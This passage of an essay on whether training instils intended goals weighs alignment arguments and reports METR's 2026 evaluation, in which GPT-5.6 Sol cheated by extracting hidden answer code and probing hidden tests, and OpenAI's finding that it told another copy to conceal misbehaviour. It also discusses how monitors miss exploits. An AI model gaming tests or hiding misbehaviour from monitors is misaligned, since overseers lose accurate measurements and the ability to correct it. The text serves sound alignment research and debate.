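Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent and natural selection differ, and they suggest that comparing the two might help explain why AI still seems shallower than people in some ways. But they argue that both processes "blindly adjust inner parameters" until the outward behaviour is right. A forager who loves honey and one who wants descendants will both climb a tree to get honey, so selecting for that behaviour does little to favour one motive over the other, and training with a reward or error signal has the same limitation.

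A small calculation shows what would help. Suppose a model could learn to aim either at working software or at passing tests. Let *d* be the share of training attempts on which these aims lead to different replies, and *q* the chance that the judge then prefers the reply that aims at working software. The net push towards that aim, per attempt, is proportional to

*d* × (2*q* − 1).

In a million attempts with *d* at 1 percent and *q* at 0.9, the two aims, working software and passing tests, differ 10,000 times. Training favours working software in 9,000 of those cases and passing tests in 1,000, a net push of 8,000 towards working software. If exploits fool the judge often enough to lower *q* to 0.4, the net push is 2,000 towards passing tests. If *d* is zero, training doesn't distinguish between the aims. These numbers are invented, and real updates vary in size, but the formula doesn't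 include the number of weights, and a larger network has room for either aim.

The formula also shows the developers' real advantage over genes, which is that they can raise *d* on purpose. For example, they can include tasks whose tests are broken, so that a model aiming only to pass has to behave visibly differently from one aiming at working software. Natural selection could not give our ancestors contraceptives to find out which of them wanted children. Developers can also raise *q* by improving the judge, but *q* is likely to fall as the work becomes harder to check. Belrose and Pope hope that each generation of controllable AI will help to control the next. One reply was that this works only if each generation can ensure that the next really is aligned. If people merely have safeguards that stop a model from doing harm, the model might behave well until its tasks became extremely hard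 for a human to oversee, and then stop behaving well.

Belrose and Pope also argue that if a model were secretly planning to kill people, gradient descent would tend to dismantle the circuitry behind the plan and reuse it for something that improves performance. But a plan that never affects the model's replies during training does not raise its error, so gradient descent does not directly remove it. The only pressure to remove it comes from other uses for the same weights. That pressure is weaker in a network with room to spare, so the absence of a bottleneck counts against the optimists here. Byrnes adds that a person can harbour a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it, which he tentatively attributes to the brain's cruder way of updating desires. Belrose saw no reason to expect a human reward system to overwrite every secret desire.

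Developers could look for such a plan directly, since they have all the weights. Soares, in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, sees this as a reason for hope, but thinks the slow pace of research into how networks work undermines it. He expects researchers to understand these networks eventually, and worries about what will happen before then. Byrnes compares the networks with aircraft. If a plane tends to pitch left in thin air, its designers can probably explain why fairly quickly, but explaining why a language model answered "apple" and not "banana" might take decades. One commenter thought researchers could develop good tools for such questions in less than a decade.

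Even if several motives can fit the same scores, that does not establish which motive training produces. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the AI company Mechanize complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book does not contain the proof its title would lead readers to expect. Tests of recent models provide some evidence on the narrower question of whether models pursue high scores in ways their developers did not intend.

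### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, the AI evaluation organization METR reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the evaluation used more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses these tasks to estimate a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts.

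METR (2026) counted an attempt as cheating if the model improved its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a disallowed strategy. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic software setup, though it gave no percentage. Cheating was so frequent that the model's estimated time horizon depended mostly on how METR counted those attempts.

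| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

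This failure differs in kind from the one in human evolution. People who use contraception fall short of what selection rewards, whereas a model that extracts the answer gets a high score. If its training rewarded test results in a similar way, its behaviour may be very close to the training signal and far from what the developers wanted. The direct route to the weights would then have worked as described in Premise 6, but with a bad result. The cheating also shows the limits of instructing a model in words, since the task instructions ruled out some of the strategies.

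The evidence doesn't show why the model cheated, because METR tested a finished model and did not trace the cheating to particular rewards in training. A model might cheat because it pursues high scores, because it tries anything that might complete a task, or because the test resembles a setting where exploits worked before. METR believes the wording of its prompts and tasks can also affect how often models cheat. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

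Part of the problem may be how companies choose training tasks. Sutskever told Patel that they have whole teams building new reinforcement learning environments, and that these teams probably take inspiration, without quite meaning to, from the public tests they want a new model to look good on. Patel suggested that the real reward hackers are the researchers. Sutskever compared the resulting models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. He would expect that student to have a worse career than a gifted student who practised for 100 hours.

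In 2023, optimists could point out that each of OpenAI's assistant models up to GPT-4 had been more robustly aligned than the one before, and they saw no strong reason for the trend to reverse. GPT-5.6 Sol reversed it on METR's measure of cheating. Developers can penalize the exploits they find, which natural selection could never do with an individual's learned habits. But the effect of the penalties depends on how many exploits the monitors catch. If they catch 80 of 100 cheating attempts, training makes the methods behind those 80 less likely and rewards the other 20 in full. The number of detected exploits would fall whether the model had stopped cheating or had shifted to methods the monitors miss.

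METR similarly worries that models could learn to hide misbehaviour. OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR finds it reassuring that OpenAI detected and shared these cases, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. For the same reason, it approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Penalizing bad intentions there could teach a model to leave them out.

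### Whether a bottleneck would help

If training without a storage limit can produce models that exploit their scores, a limit might make them pursue what their developers want. The simulated cheetahs of Shuvaev and colleagues offer some support, since the compressed ones learned no tricks. But compressed and uncompressed cheetahs received the same reward, so the limit changed how they moved without changing the reward. The tricks earned about as much reward as running, so even a slight preference for compact solutions could have ruled them out. A programming model that cannot solve a problem honestly faces a much larger difference in reward, between failing and passing, so a slight preference may not stop it from cheating.

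Sutskever gives a reason to expect benefits from a short reward specification. He thinks complex signals can be very useful, but simple ones are useful in a broader range of situations. Human emotions evolved mostly in our mammal ancestors and are fairly simple, and he believes their simplicity is why they still serve us well in a world so different from the one that shaped them. He admits that hunger is an exception where food is abundant. A commenter on Byrnes's essay was less hopeful about copying these drives into AI, arguing that the genes behind our concern for others may contain little information but evolved to work with ordinary human experience, and a network in training has no comparable experience.

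Limiting how much a network can store could help or hurt, depending on which solution is shorter. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts lists, and the proper program takes 100 characters, or 800 bits. An exploit that stores the expected answers might need 80 bits for each test, so a bottleneck would favour the exploit if there were fewer than ten tests and the proper program if there were more. But an exploit that opens the file containing the answers might take only 30 characters, or 240 bits, however many tests there are. GPT-5.6 Sol used an exploit of this general kind when it extracted hidden source code, and a tighter storage limit could make such exploits more likely.
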